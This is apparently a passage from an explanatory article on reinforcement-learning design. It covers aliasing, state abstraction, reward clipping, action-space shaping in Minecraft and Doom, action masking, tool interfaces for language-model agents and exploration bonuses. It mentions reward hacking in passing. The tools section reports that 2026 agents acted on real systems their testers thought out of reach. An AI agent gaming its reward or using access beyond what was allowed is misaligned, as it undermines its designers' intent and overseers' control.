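The best fixed action does much worse. An agent that always moves right earns 1 from L, but from R it pushes against the wall forever and earns 0. Its expected return is 0.5, and always moving left does no better.

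| What the agent has | Expected return | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One bit of memory | $(1 + \gamma)/2$ | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| A coin | $1/(2 - \gamma)$ | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| One fixed action | $1/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two actions in two distinguishable cells allow four deterministic policies, by the counting rule from the video app. Aliasing leaves two and removes the only policy that goes straight to G from both ends. How much reward the agent loses also depends on where it starts. If it always started in L, "always right" would earn 1 and aliasing would not reduce the reward.

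### Policies without memory

A *memoryless* policy chooses its action from the current observation alone. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, describe a maze in which an agent senses only its immediate surroundings, so two cells look the same. If the agent always makes the same choice in those cells, it loops without ever reaching the reward, so it has to choose between east and west at random. They prove that, for any reward, the amount of randomness a memoryless policy needs has an upper limit that depends on the amount of aliasing (different states producing the same observation).

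Choosing at random between the right actions isn't always best, however. In another of their examples, two states look alike, and the action that earns a high reward in one brings a large penalty in the other. A third action brings a moderate penalty in both but leads to a state where every action earns a high reward. An agent that can't tell the two states apart may do best to take the third action, which it would never choose if it could distinguish them.

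Finding a good memoryless policy can be hard even for someone who knows the environment exactly. Michael Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, and even the best can perform very poorly, as "always right" does in the three cells. Müller and Montúfar (2021) report in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* that the problem is still NP-hard when policies can choose actions at random, and that a search that improves the policy in small steps can get stuck at one that is better than every nearby policy but isn't the best overall.

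They trace some of this difficulty to aliasing. Suppose the agent in the three cells moves right with probability $p$. Its expected return is

$$V(p) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p}{0.1 + 0.9p} + \frac{1 - p}{1 - 0.9p}\right)$$

Over a common denominator, this is a ratio of two polynomials of degree two. Müller and Montúfar prove that when only the choice for one observation varies, the degree is at most the number of states that can produce that observation. Here that number is two, and the curve has a single peak at $p = 0.5$. The curve can be more complicated when more states produce the same observation. The peak also moves with the starting odds. If the agent starts in L 80% of the time, it does best to move right about 70% of the time, for a return of 0.93, compared with 0.8 for always moving right.

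Memory makes better policies possible but leaves more policies to search. With unlimited memory, finding the best policy for a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which is thought to be harder than any problem in NP. For an unlimited number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. These are worst-case results, and the three cells are easy to solve by any method. Müller and Montúfar note that a designer can handle finite memory as a reward machine does, by adding the memory's contents to the state.

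### When merging states costs nothing

Ignoring some differences between states is often the purpose of the design. A *state abstraction* is a rule for merging states, and it helps if it removes only differences that don't matter. The strictest standard is *bisimulation*. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it, two states $s$ and $s'$ may share a group only if, for every action $a$ and every group $C$ of merged states,

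$$r(s,a) = r(s',a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr(C \mid s,a) = \Pr(C \mid s',a)$$

Here $\Pr(C \mid s,a)$ is the chance that taking $a$ in $s$ leads to a state in $C$. Each action must give the same reward in both states and lead to each group with the same probability. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a dishwashing robot, which can merge situations that differ only in the wallpaper, but not ones that differ in where the dishes are or how dirty they are.

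Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman brought the competing definitions into one framework in 2006, which *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* summarises as five types of abstraction. One type, looser than bisimulation, merges states if each action has the same optimal value in both. An action's optimal value is the return from taking it and then acting as well as possible. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) reports Li, Walsh and Littman's observation that this merging preserves the optimal values. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) describes a still looser test, due to Andrew McCallum, which requires only that two states have the same best action and the same value for it.

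L and R fail all of these tests. Each has an optimal value of 1, but the best action in L is to move right and the best action in R is to move left. If the designer changes the actions to "towards G" and "away from G", each action has the same effect in L as in R, so the two cells satisfy even the strict definition and the agent loses nothing by confusing them. Whether an observation is good enough therefore depends on the action space.

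Approximate merging needs more care because small losses can add up. In R, moving right has an optimal value of 0.9, only 0.1 below the best action, since the agent can bump into the wall once and then go left. A lemma in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) shows that if every action a policy takes is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, assuming optimal play afterwards, then always following that policy loses at most $\varepsilon/(1 - \gamma)$ in total. Here that limit is $0.1/(1 - 0.9) = 1$, which is the entire reward. An agent that starts in R and always moves right loses exactly this much, because it repeats the small mistake at every step.

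By these standards, converting the screen to greyscale is harmless in a game where colour affects neither the score nor what happens next. Few designers could check this exactly for a whole game, because they would have to compare every pair of states that the conversion merges. More recent research relaxes the requirement. For example, *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* replaces strict groups with "soft" abstractions of both states and actions.

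### When more history does not help

Longer histories don't always repair aliasing. In *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*, Finney, Gardiol and colleagues (2002) trained agents in a simulated world of coloured blocks. The agents had to pick up a green block after removing anything on top of it. Some agents received the colour and position of every block. Others had a *deictic* representation, which describes objects by pointing, as in "the block I am looking at". These agents observed only the blocks they were attending to and could shift their attention.

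The researchers expected pointing to help. In the smaller setup, it cut the number of possible observations from about 10 billion to 512 or 4,096, depending on the version. But with the neural-network learner, the agents that pointed showed no advantage, and they did worse when the researchers added another block, even though their input included past observations and actions. A learner that built a decision tree to pick out the useful parts of the history was faster at first but never mastered the task.

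Some histories don't contain the missing fact. Suppose the agent is looking at a red block. If it has just looked up from the green block, its history shows that the red one is in the way. If it jumped to the red block from the table, it can't tell, however far back its record goes. An agent with a good policy avoids this by looking at the green block first, but an agent that has just started learning moves its attention at random. Finney and colleagues conclude that past observations are of little use until the agent has a good policy. The three cells are easier for a new agent because bumping into a wall shows it where it is.

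Changing the actions helped more than adding history. The researchers altered "pick up" to take the top block of whichever stack the agent was looking at, and removed two actions for moving attention between markers. The agents that pointed then learned as fast as the others in the smaller setup and slightly faster in the larger one. They still didn't usually find the best policy, but there was now a reasonable one that required no memory. The experiments were small, with five or ten runs per curve, and tested only learners that estimate action values directly.

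Lázaro-Gredilla, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fast exploration and learning of latent graphs with aliased observations* that attaching recent observations also becomes impractical when the important clue came long ago. One alternative is a *recurrent* network, which carries a learned summary forward from step to step. Another is a model of the environment that estimates which hidden state the agent is in. Their method allows several hidden places to share one observation and sends the agent where it expects to learn most about how those places connect. They report that it recovers the map of these connections exponentially faster than random exploration, but they don't test whether the map helps an agent earn more reward.

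It is hard to tell whether memory is what improves an agent's score. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) criticises existing tests for leaving out common kinds of missing information, such as objects hidden from view and opponents with unknown intentions. It recommends tasks in which agents that receive more of the state clearly outperform those that receive less, so that there is something for memory to recover. It also provides a library of such tasks, POBAX.

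The three cells meet that standard, because an agent with full observation earns 1 and the best fixed action earns 0.5. One bit of memory recovers nine tenths of that gap. But flipping a coin recovers about eight tenths without memory, so an experimenter who compared memory only with fixed actions would overestimate the benefit of memory.

### Counting every reward as one

Reward clipping changes which policies training favours, but leaves every policy available. Mnih and colleagues trained their agents on a score in which every gain counted as 1 and every loss as −1, but judged them by the real game score. The clipped score is a *proxy reward*, a reward used in training in place of what the designer wants. Mnih and colleagues warned that clipping might hurt performance, because the agent can't tell large rewards from small ones.

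They clipped rewards so that one learning rate would work for every game. Training changes a network's weights in proportion to its errors, and errors are larger in games with larger scores. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, calculate that doubling the values a network has to predict quadruples the changes to its lower layers. They also measured the typical size of these changes in each of 57 games. Across 95% of the games, the typical size ranged over more than six orders of magnitude without clipping and almost four with it.

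Clipping makes the agent maximise how often it scores instead of how much. In Pong this is harmless, because every point is already worth 1 or −1. Van Hasselt and colleagues write that a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth up to 1,600 points, but counts the same as a pellet under clipping. The agent therefore gets more reward for eating two pellets than for eating the most valuable ghost.

"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" compared an agent trained on clipped rewards in Ms. Pac-Man with one that learned from the real score using Pop-Art, the paper's method. It reports that the clipped agent showed no more interest in ghosts than in pellets, while the Pop-Art agent actively hunted ghosts and scored 4,964 points instead of 2,711. The argument is sound, but the evidence for hunting is a description of the play together with the scores, not a count of ghosts eaten. The paper also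 says a pellet is worth 25 points, which is hard to reconcile with its results. An average of 4,963.8 over 100 games makes 496,380 points in total, which isn't a multiple of 25, as it would be if everything else in the game also scored in multiples of 25.

| Game | Clipped rewards | Real rewards with Pop-Art | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,711 | 4,964 | 6,952 |
| Centipede | 5,409 | 49,066 | 12,017 |
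| Gopher | 14,841 | 56,218 | 2,413 |
| Time Pilot | 8,339 | 4,870 | 5,229 |
| Video Pinball | 309,942 | 56,287 | 17,668 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 | 10,250 |

Training on the unclipped score did not always lead to a higher score. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and this safer strategy earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which limits both agents to planning about a dozen seconds ahead. At 15 decisions a second, a reward 12 seconds away counts for 16% of its value. Because of this discounting, the Pop-Art agent's objective also differed from the final score.

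Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference was only 0.4 percentage points. (Both agents scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, so that game doesn't help to compare them.) *Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests that clipping does well because many Atari games happen to be designed in a way that suits collecting many rewards of any size. A designer can't count on this in other environments.

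### How later agents dropped clipping

Pop-Art rescales the values that the network has to predict and leaves the rewards alone. It keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the training targets $Y$, and trains the network on

$$\tilde{Y} = \frac{Y - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Changing $\sigma$ alone would change every prediction. Suppose $\mu$ is 0, $\sigma$ is 100 and the network outputs 2, which stands for 200 points. If a large score raises $\sigma$ to 400, the same output would stand for 800 points. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the last layer at the same time, so that the output becomes 0.5 and still stands for 200. Unlike clipping, this rescaling keeps large rewards larger than small ones. It also narrowed the range of weight changes across games to less than two orders of magnitude.

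The comparison with DQN changed both the reward and the way the network learned, so it doesn't isolate the effect of clipping. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) comes closer to isolating it because it tested Pop-Art with and without clipping. A single agent trained on all 57 games reached a median of 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped rewards. Without Pop-Art, the same system reached about 60% with clipping and close to 0% without it. Pop-Art's rescaling let the agent learn without clipping, although clipping still gave slightly higher scores.

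*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes reward clipping and fixed discounting as handcrafted objectives that simplify learning but differ from the objective researchers use to evaluate the agent. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), *target compression* performed significantly better than Pop-Art on Atari and became the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards. Agent57, the leading Atari agent of 2020, used it.

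Target compression trains the network on a squashed version of each action's value, which grows more slowly as the value rises. A common choice is close to $h(x) = \sqrt{x + 1} - 1$ for positive values. This function maps 1,600 to about 39 and 25 to about 4.1, which keeps their order but shrinks the gap between them.

Where outcomes are random, squashing can still change which action the agent prefers, even though its purpose is to keep the numbers in the network small. In the earlier choice between a guaranteed 5 points and an even chance of 11 or nothing, an agent that maximises expected score takes the gamble. After squashing, the sure option is worth $h(5) = 1.45$ and the gamble $\tfrac{1}{2}h(11) = 1.23$, so the agent avoids the risk and takes the 5 points.

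## Minecraft and Doom: adding, removing and merging actions

An Atari joystick offers at most 18 actions, few enough for an agent to try them all within seconds. Doom and Minecraft are three-dimensional games played with dozens of buttons, some of which the player has to hold down or combine, and a mouse that can move by any amount. People who train agents on these games usually simplify the controls first. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) calls this *action space shaping* and reports that every top participant in the Doom and Minecraft competitions did it.

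### Three ways to change the controls

Their survey of competition entries and research agents describes three common changes:

- *Removing actions.* Designers of Minecraft agents often remove "sneak", which the task doesn't need, and "backward", because an untrained agent that can go both ways jitters on the spot instead of exploring. They can also remove a choice by fixing a button on.
- *Turning continuous actions into steps.* Instead of moving the mouse freely, the agent turns the camera by a fixed angle. If the angle is too large, the agent can't aim precisely, and if it is too small, turning takes many steps.
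- *Merging button combinations.* A keyboard gives the agent a separate yes-or-no choice for each key. Merging puts every permitted combination on a single list, which standard Q-learning requires. Ten keys already have 1,024 combinations, so designers usually drop some keys or combinations as well.

In MineRL, a competition to obtain a diamond in Minecraft, the organisers' interface had more than a dozen discrete actions and two continuous ones. All four ranked entries in the survey removed actions and replaced continuous control with discrete steps, and the top two also merged the remaining actions.

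| Place | What the agent chose at each step | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | One item from a list of 10 | 10 |
| 2nd | One item from a list of 216 | 216 |
| 3rd | Ten separate settings with 2 to 40 options each | 9,676,800 |
| 5th | Ten separate settings with 2 to 8 options each | 483,840 |

The winner had the shortest list of actions, but the entries also used different learning methods, so the ranking doesn't show that the short list was why it won.

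### Sixty steps on one button

To collect a log in Minecraft, a player has to hit a tree for three seconds without letting go. At 20 steps a second, an agent has to choose "attack" 60 times in a row. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, consider a random policy that already faces the tree and presses the button half the time. Its chance of success is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{60} \approx 10^{-18}$$

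This policy would need about $2^{61}$ steps on average, or 3.7 billion years of play, to produce its first unbroken run of 60. With the button fixed on, the chance is 1 as long as the agent keeps facing the tree.

An agent that presses the button 90% of the time has a 0.2% chance of holding it for 60 steps, while one that presses it 99% of the time has a 55% chance. An agent that has already learned from human players to hold the button therefore doesn't need a fixed button. Repeating each choice for four steps, as the Atari agents did, would also help, since an agent that presses the button half the time would have a 1 in 32,768 chance of making the 15 choices in a row.

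An agent whose "attack" action is always on can't face something without attacking it. It has to look away from anything that should stay intact, including a crafting table it has just put down. This may matter little if the task is to dig for diamonds. If the designers later want the agent to look after animals or inspect a building, it will need behaviour that they have removed.

### Where fewer actions helped and where they did not

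Kanervisto and colleagues trained agents with different controls in four game environments and a toy task, where an agent has to reach a goal on a flat surface. In the toy task, when agents had tank-like controls, which turn the agent and drive it forward, adding backward and sideways movement slowed learning. The paper says this shows that removing actions can be "detrimental", which looks like a mistake, since the agents with fewer actions learned faster. Agents that chose each button separately also coped better with extra actions than agents that chose from a single merged list.

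Removing unnecessary actions helped most clearly in StarCraft II, a strategy game with hundreds of basic actions and up to billions of ways to fill in their details. It helped in two of four small tasks taken from the game. The agent learned faster when it had to gather minerals and gas, and reached a higher final score when it had to produce soldiers. Even a random policy did better on these two tasks with fewer actions. Removing actions made no difference in the other two tasks, where the agent only had to collect scattered objects or fight a small battle.

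In Obstacle Tower, a platform game with randomly generated levels, every agent that could move backward learned more slowly. In Atari games, there was no clear difference on average between agents with all 18 joystick actions and agents with only the actions each game needs. In the racing game Enduro, agents with the full set scored higher, although the extra actions did nothing new. Kanervisto and colleagues don't explain this, but the extra actions may have duplicated useful ones, making agents more likely to choose those when acting at random.

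Removing actions hurt agents' performance in Doom. The smallest set of controls let the agent move forward, turn left and, where there were enemies, attack. An agent with these controls can still face any direction, but to aim slightly to the right it has to turn almost a full circle. In the harder scenarios, which involved finding medical kits in a maze or fighting enemies, agents did better with more buttons. With continuous mouse control, however, agents learned only in the simplest scenario.

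Merging buttons into one list had no clear benefit in any of the games. Kanervisto and colleagues advise designers to start with only the necessary actions, replace continuous controls with discrete actions, keep buttons separate, and restore removed actions once the agent can learn. Restoring actions can make reward hacking worse by giving the agent finer control, as in the traffic simulator discussed later.

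### Three routes to a diamond

Minecraft's diamonds lie deep underground, and a player needs an iron pickaxe to mine them. Making the pickaxe requires a sequence of other items, from logs and planks to a furnace and iron ingots. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get a diamond. Three research projects gave their agents different controls for this task.

Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, kept the ordinary mouse and keyboard, so their agent had to craft as people do, by opening menus and dragging items into slots. When they trained an agent from scratch with reinforcement learning, it earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.

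The researchers therefore taught the agent to imitate people first. They recorded every keypress and mouse movement while contractors played for about 2,000 hours. A separate network learned from these recordings to infer a player's actions from video, and then labelled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet. The agent learned to copy the labelled play, trained further on videos of the early game, and then practised with reinforcement learning for 1.3 million ten-minute episodes.

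The finished agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, compared with 57% for human players who were trying to make a diamond pickaxe. It collected diamonds in almost 20% of episodes (humans 15%) and crafted a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% (humans 12%). Baker and colleagues report that earlier agents with simplified controls had found diamonds in only about 0.1% of 15-minute episodes, so simpler controls alone were not enough.

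The agent also had to keep its imitated skills during later training. The researchers added a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from those of the imitating policy. Without it, the agent got no further than logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, probably because it forgot the skills it needed later before it had a chance to use them.

DreamerV3, from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, used no human play. It learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and improves its policy on imagined sequences. Its designers made the controls much easier:

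- All actions were on a single list.
- Crafting an item was a single action, with no menu.
- They adopted an altered rule for breaking blocks, because a policy that picks actions at random would struggle to hold a key down for long.
- A single jump command kept the key pressed for 200 milliseconds, because one step was too short to trigger a jump.

The agent also received an exact count of every item it carried, and a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones from log to diamond. At the end of training, it obtained diamonds in 0.4% of episodes of up to 30 minutes. All ten trained agents found at least one diamond during training. Each trained for 100 million steps, or at least 2,778 episodes, and even a 0.4% success rate over that many episodes would produce about 11 diamonds.

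The *Nature* version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), describes the algorithm as "applied out of the box". The learning algorithm did use the same settings for more than 150 tasks, but the researchers adapted Minecraft's controls. DreamerV3 still had to discover the whole chain of items for itself, and none of the other algorithms they ran on the task found a diamond.

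*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) returned to the mouse and keyboard and the game's own crafting menus. At each step, its agent, Dreamer 4, chooses whether to press each of 23 keys and selects one of 121 mouse movements, which gives about a billion combinations. The designers still simplified the controls by replacing continuous mouse movement with discrete steps.

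The agent learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never practised in the real game. It first learned a world model and learned to imitate relevant parts of the recordings, then improved through reinforcement learning inside the model. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found diamonds in seven (0.7%). The best VPT agent trained without practice in the game rarely got beyond making sticks.

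| Agent | Controls | What the controls made easy | Experience | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | Mouse and keyboard | Copying people | Human video, then 1.3 million episodes | Almost 20% of 10-minute episodes |
| DreamerV3 | One list, with crafting commands and altered block breaking | Finding useful actions by chance | 100 million steps, no human play | 0.4% of episodes of up to 30 minutes |
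| Dreamer 4 | Mouse and keyboard | Copying people | Human recordings, no practice in the game | 0.7% of 60-minute episodes |

These percentages show that the best controls depend on how the agent learns, but they don't rank the algorithms, because the agents had different amounts of time, information and practice. Random exploration is almost hopeless with a mouse and keyboard, but an agent that uses them can learn from people who use the same controls. Simplified controls make exploration easier, but ordinary recordings of human play no longer match the agent's actions directly.

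The best action space also depends on the task. *OpenHA* (2025) compared several for Minecraft agents and found that none was best for every task, because some suited moving around and others handling particular objects precisely. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore trains one agent to switch between action spaces as it plays.

### Masking actions that are impossible for now

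Some useful actions are impossible at certain moments. For example, an agent can't buy an item without enough gold. Designers can penalise the agent for choosing an impossible action, or use a *mask*, which blocks the action for that step only. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) explains how a mask affects learning.

The policy network gives each action $a_i$ a score $l_i$, and a formula called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

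$$\pi(a_i) = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

In their example, four actions each have a score of 1 and a probability of 0.25. If $a_3$ is impossible, the mask replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as $-10^8$, before the formula converts the scores to probabilities. The probability of $a_3$ becomes practically zero, and the other three rise to a third each.

Suppose the agent picks $a_1$ and earns a return of 1. Training changes the scores in proportion to the *gradient*, which measures how a small change in each score would affect the expected return:

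| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $a_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient without a mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gradient with $a_3$ masked | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The masked action, $a_3$, has a gradient of zero, so its score stays at 1. After one update with a step size of 1, the scores of $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_4$ become 1.67, 0.67 and 0.67. If the mask is then removed, the agent picks $a_3$ 23% of the time, more often than $a_2$ or $a_4$, at 16% each. In a real network, the actions share most of their weights, so a masked action's score can still change. But the agent never tries the action while it is masked, so it gets no evidence that the action is bad.

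Huang and Ontañón compared masking invalid actions with penalizing them in a small strategy game where a worker collects resources. At each step, the agent selects a square and gives a command to the unit on it. On the largest map, usually only two of the 576 squares hold a unit the agent can command, so a random choice finds one about once in 288 tries. The mask blocked invalid choices of unit and attack target, but not every invalid command.

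| Map | Best result with a penalty | With the mask | Trained with the mask, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40 | 17.4 |

Agents trained with a mask learned the task on every map. Penalties worked only on the smallest map, and even there a full-point penalty per invalid choice discouraged exploration so much that the agent collected nothing. When the researchers removed the mask after training, scores fell, and on the largest map the agent wasted about 150 of at most 200 actions per game on invalid units. These agents still did much better than the penalised ones, as Huang and Ontañón say, except on the smallest map, where an agent with a small penalty scored 40. Each result is an average over only four training runs.

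If the mask is removed in this game, the agent mostly just wastes turns, because the invalid commands have no effect. The zero gradient for masked commands would matter more if designers used a mask to block commands that work but cause damage. The agent would not have learned to avoid those commands, so nothing would stop it from using them once the mask was removed.

### Tools and commands as actions

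A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as a file editor or a web search, or by typing commands. *ToolMenuBench* (2026) calls the tools shown to the model at each step its immediate action space. Adding tools can make an agent worse. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a test of agents that operate a computer, researchers replaced a filtered menu with all 158 available tools. On tasks where tools help, accuracy fell from 24.9% to 18.0%, and the model used tools less often. The researchers attribute this to the length of the tool descriptions.

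Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built an early system around this idea, *SWE-agent*, to fix software. They argued that language models, like people, work better with an interface made for them, so they gave the model commands for editing files, moving around a project and running tests. It solved 12.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, far more than earlier models that couldn't interact with the code. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interface, because SWE-agent could also take actions that the earlier models couldn't.

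*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) compared six sets of tools while trying to keep the available actions the same. Three models attempted each of 65 software problems ten times with each set, for 11,700 runs in total. The share of problems solved was similar for all six sets, but writing Python code took 41.6% fewer steps than using a plain *shell* (a program that runs typed commands). Simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files made success more consistent. For the weakest model, they raised the estimated chance of solving the same problem nine times out of nine from 2.0% to 9.4%.

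The format of actions alone can also affect success. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) gave models identical actions either as typed commands or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which presents them as named tools with labelled inputs. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the model Qwen3-14B scored 56.7% with commands and 20.1% with tools. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it scored 59.5% with commands and 64.4% with tools. Some of the difference comes from mistakes in writing out actions, but the format also changed which actions the model chose. With tools, the model shifted about 6% of its valid actions on WebShop from searching to clicking.

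Xu et al. and Shi et al. tested models that had already finished training. Their results show that an interface changes what an existing policy does, but they don't show what a model would learn if it trained with that interface.

Designers of these agents also decide how much to restrict them. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes how RepairAgent limits the tools available at each stage of a repair, much as a mask does, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a general-purpose shell. Although a shell is a single tool, its action space includes every program it can run and everything those programs can reach, and nobody has listed all of these in advance. In 2026, agents from several laboratories acted on real systems that their testers had thought were out of reach.

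## Montezuma's Revenge: behaviour that is rewarded but never found

Designers of Minecraft agents simplify the controls because random play would otherwise almost never achieve anything. Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game, needs only a joystick, but most early agents still scored close to zero. The player guides a character through rooms full of traps to collect keys and treasure. The first level has 24 rooms, and the player earns the first points by picking up a key in the starting room.

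*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) divides the route to this key into five parts: climbing down a ladder, getting down a rope, climbing down a second ladder, jumping over a skull and climbing up a third ladder. The game gives no points for the first four parts. Researchers call a reward *sparse* if it is zero almost all the time.

### The odds of finding the first reward

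Random play becomes less likely to succeed with every exact action a task requires, as with holding down the attack button in Minecraft. An agent that chooses at random between two actions, and must choose correctly 20 times in a row, succeeds with probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. Until the first success, every attempt earns zero, so the rewards provide no evidence that any action is better than another. The same problem occurs when language models are trained on mathematics questions that they never answer correctly.

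Montezuma's Revenge is more forgiving, because a player can make many harmless moves on the way to the key. Salimans and Chen report that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. The original DQN agents trained for about 50 million steps, enough to get the key roughly a hundred times by acting at random, but they scored zero. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that failing to leave the first room isn't necessarily a failure of exploration. Other agents without special exploration methods reliably reached about 2,500 points, but finding what lies several rooms further on is harder.

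One solution is to start the agent close to the reward. Salimans and Chen recorded a game that scored 71,500 points and first trained their agent from positions near the end of it. Whenever at least 20% of the agent's attempts matched the recording's score from that point on, they moved the starting point back a little. The agent therefore only had to discover a short stretch at a time before reaching a part of the game it could already play.

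If a task needs $N$ exact actions, this reduces the learning time from roughly $2^N$ steps to roughly $N^2$. For 20 actions, that is hundreds of steps instead of a million. The trained agent scored 74,500, but its average score fell to 10,000 when the game randomly repeated some of its actions. The method also needs a recording of someone who has already found the reward.

### Bonuses for new screens

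Designers who have no recording can reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. The simplest *novelty bonus* depends on how often the agent has visited each state, and shrinks as the count rises. Exact counts don't work for Atari, because the same screen rarely appears twice.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replace the count with a *pseudo-count*. They train a model that estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a screen before the model learns from it and $\rho'$ the probability just afterwards. If the model worked by counting, these would be

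$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

where $\hat N$ is the number of earlier visits to the screen and $\hat n$ the total number of screens. Solving for $\hat N$ gives

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1 - \rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

For example, a rise from 1% to 1.98% corresponds to one earlier visit, and a rise from 50% to 50.5% corresponds to about 50 visits. A screen the agent has never seen can have a pseudo-count above zero if it resembles familiar ones.

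The bonus was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$, which is 0.5 for a new screen, about 0.05 after one visit and 0.005 after a hundred. After 50 million frames, agents with the bonus had visited 15 rooms, compared with two for agents without it. The agents with the bonus had an average score of 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames.

The agent's score also depended on how the designers defined the end of a game. In experiments with a different learning algorithm, Bellemare and colleagues found that treating each lost life as the end of a game cut the average score from 1,127 to 143. An agent trained this way plans as though nothing follows a lost life, so it has more reason to avoid risky places.

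### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues measure novelty with two neural networks. The first, called the target, has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second, called the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent encounters. The bonus for an observation $o$ is the predictor's squared error:

$$i(o) = \lVert \hat f(o) - f(o) \rVert^2$$

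The target's numbers have no useful meaning and only give the predictor something to learn. The predictor tends to do worse on screens unlike those it has trained on. This method, *random network distillation* (RND), takes little computation because it needs neither visit counts nor a model of the game.

RND agents averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. Even agents that received only the bonus consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms. On Pitfall, a game with rarer rewards, RND agents found no positive reward.

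RND agents also struggled with a choice whose reward comes much later. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens any door but works only once. The final room lies behind two locked doors, so the agent has to leave two easier doors shut even though opening them would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues report that the agent rarely found this plan because the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points.

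*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out that RND depends on a suitable choice of random weights and that its bonus disappears as the predictor improves. The predictor can become accurate on screens the agent has hardly visited, which leaves the agent little reason to visit them. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution instead of fixing it. This makes it possible to analyse mathematically how the bonus shrinks, but the analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent. The paper acknowledges that a neural network may give similar states similar distributions.

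### The noisy television

Earlier bonuses often rewarded the agent for failing to predict the *next* screen. If such an agent finds a television showing random static, it can never predict the next picture, so it keeps earning a bonus for as long as it watches. Tossing a fair coin has the same effect. If the agent codes heads as 1 and tails as 0, its best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 however many tosses it has seen.

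Burda and colleagues observed a version of this in Montezuma's Revenge, which they had set to repeat the agent's previous action at random. An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next screen averaged 400 points. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms because it could never predict whether its next step at the boundary would take it across.

One response is to reward *improvement* in prediction instead of error. The agent then gets no reward from static once it has learned all it can about it, but Burda and colleagues note that improvement tends to take a lot of computation to measure. RND instead trains the predictor to reproduce the target's output, which is always the same for the same screen. At the room boundary, the predictor only has to match the output for the current screen.

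RND doesn't remove every form of the problem. If a television shows static that never repeats, every picture is a new input, even though the target network's output for each one is fixed. The bonus then fades only if the predictor learns to predict the target's output for static it hasn't seen.

### Go-Explore: return first, then explore

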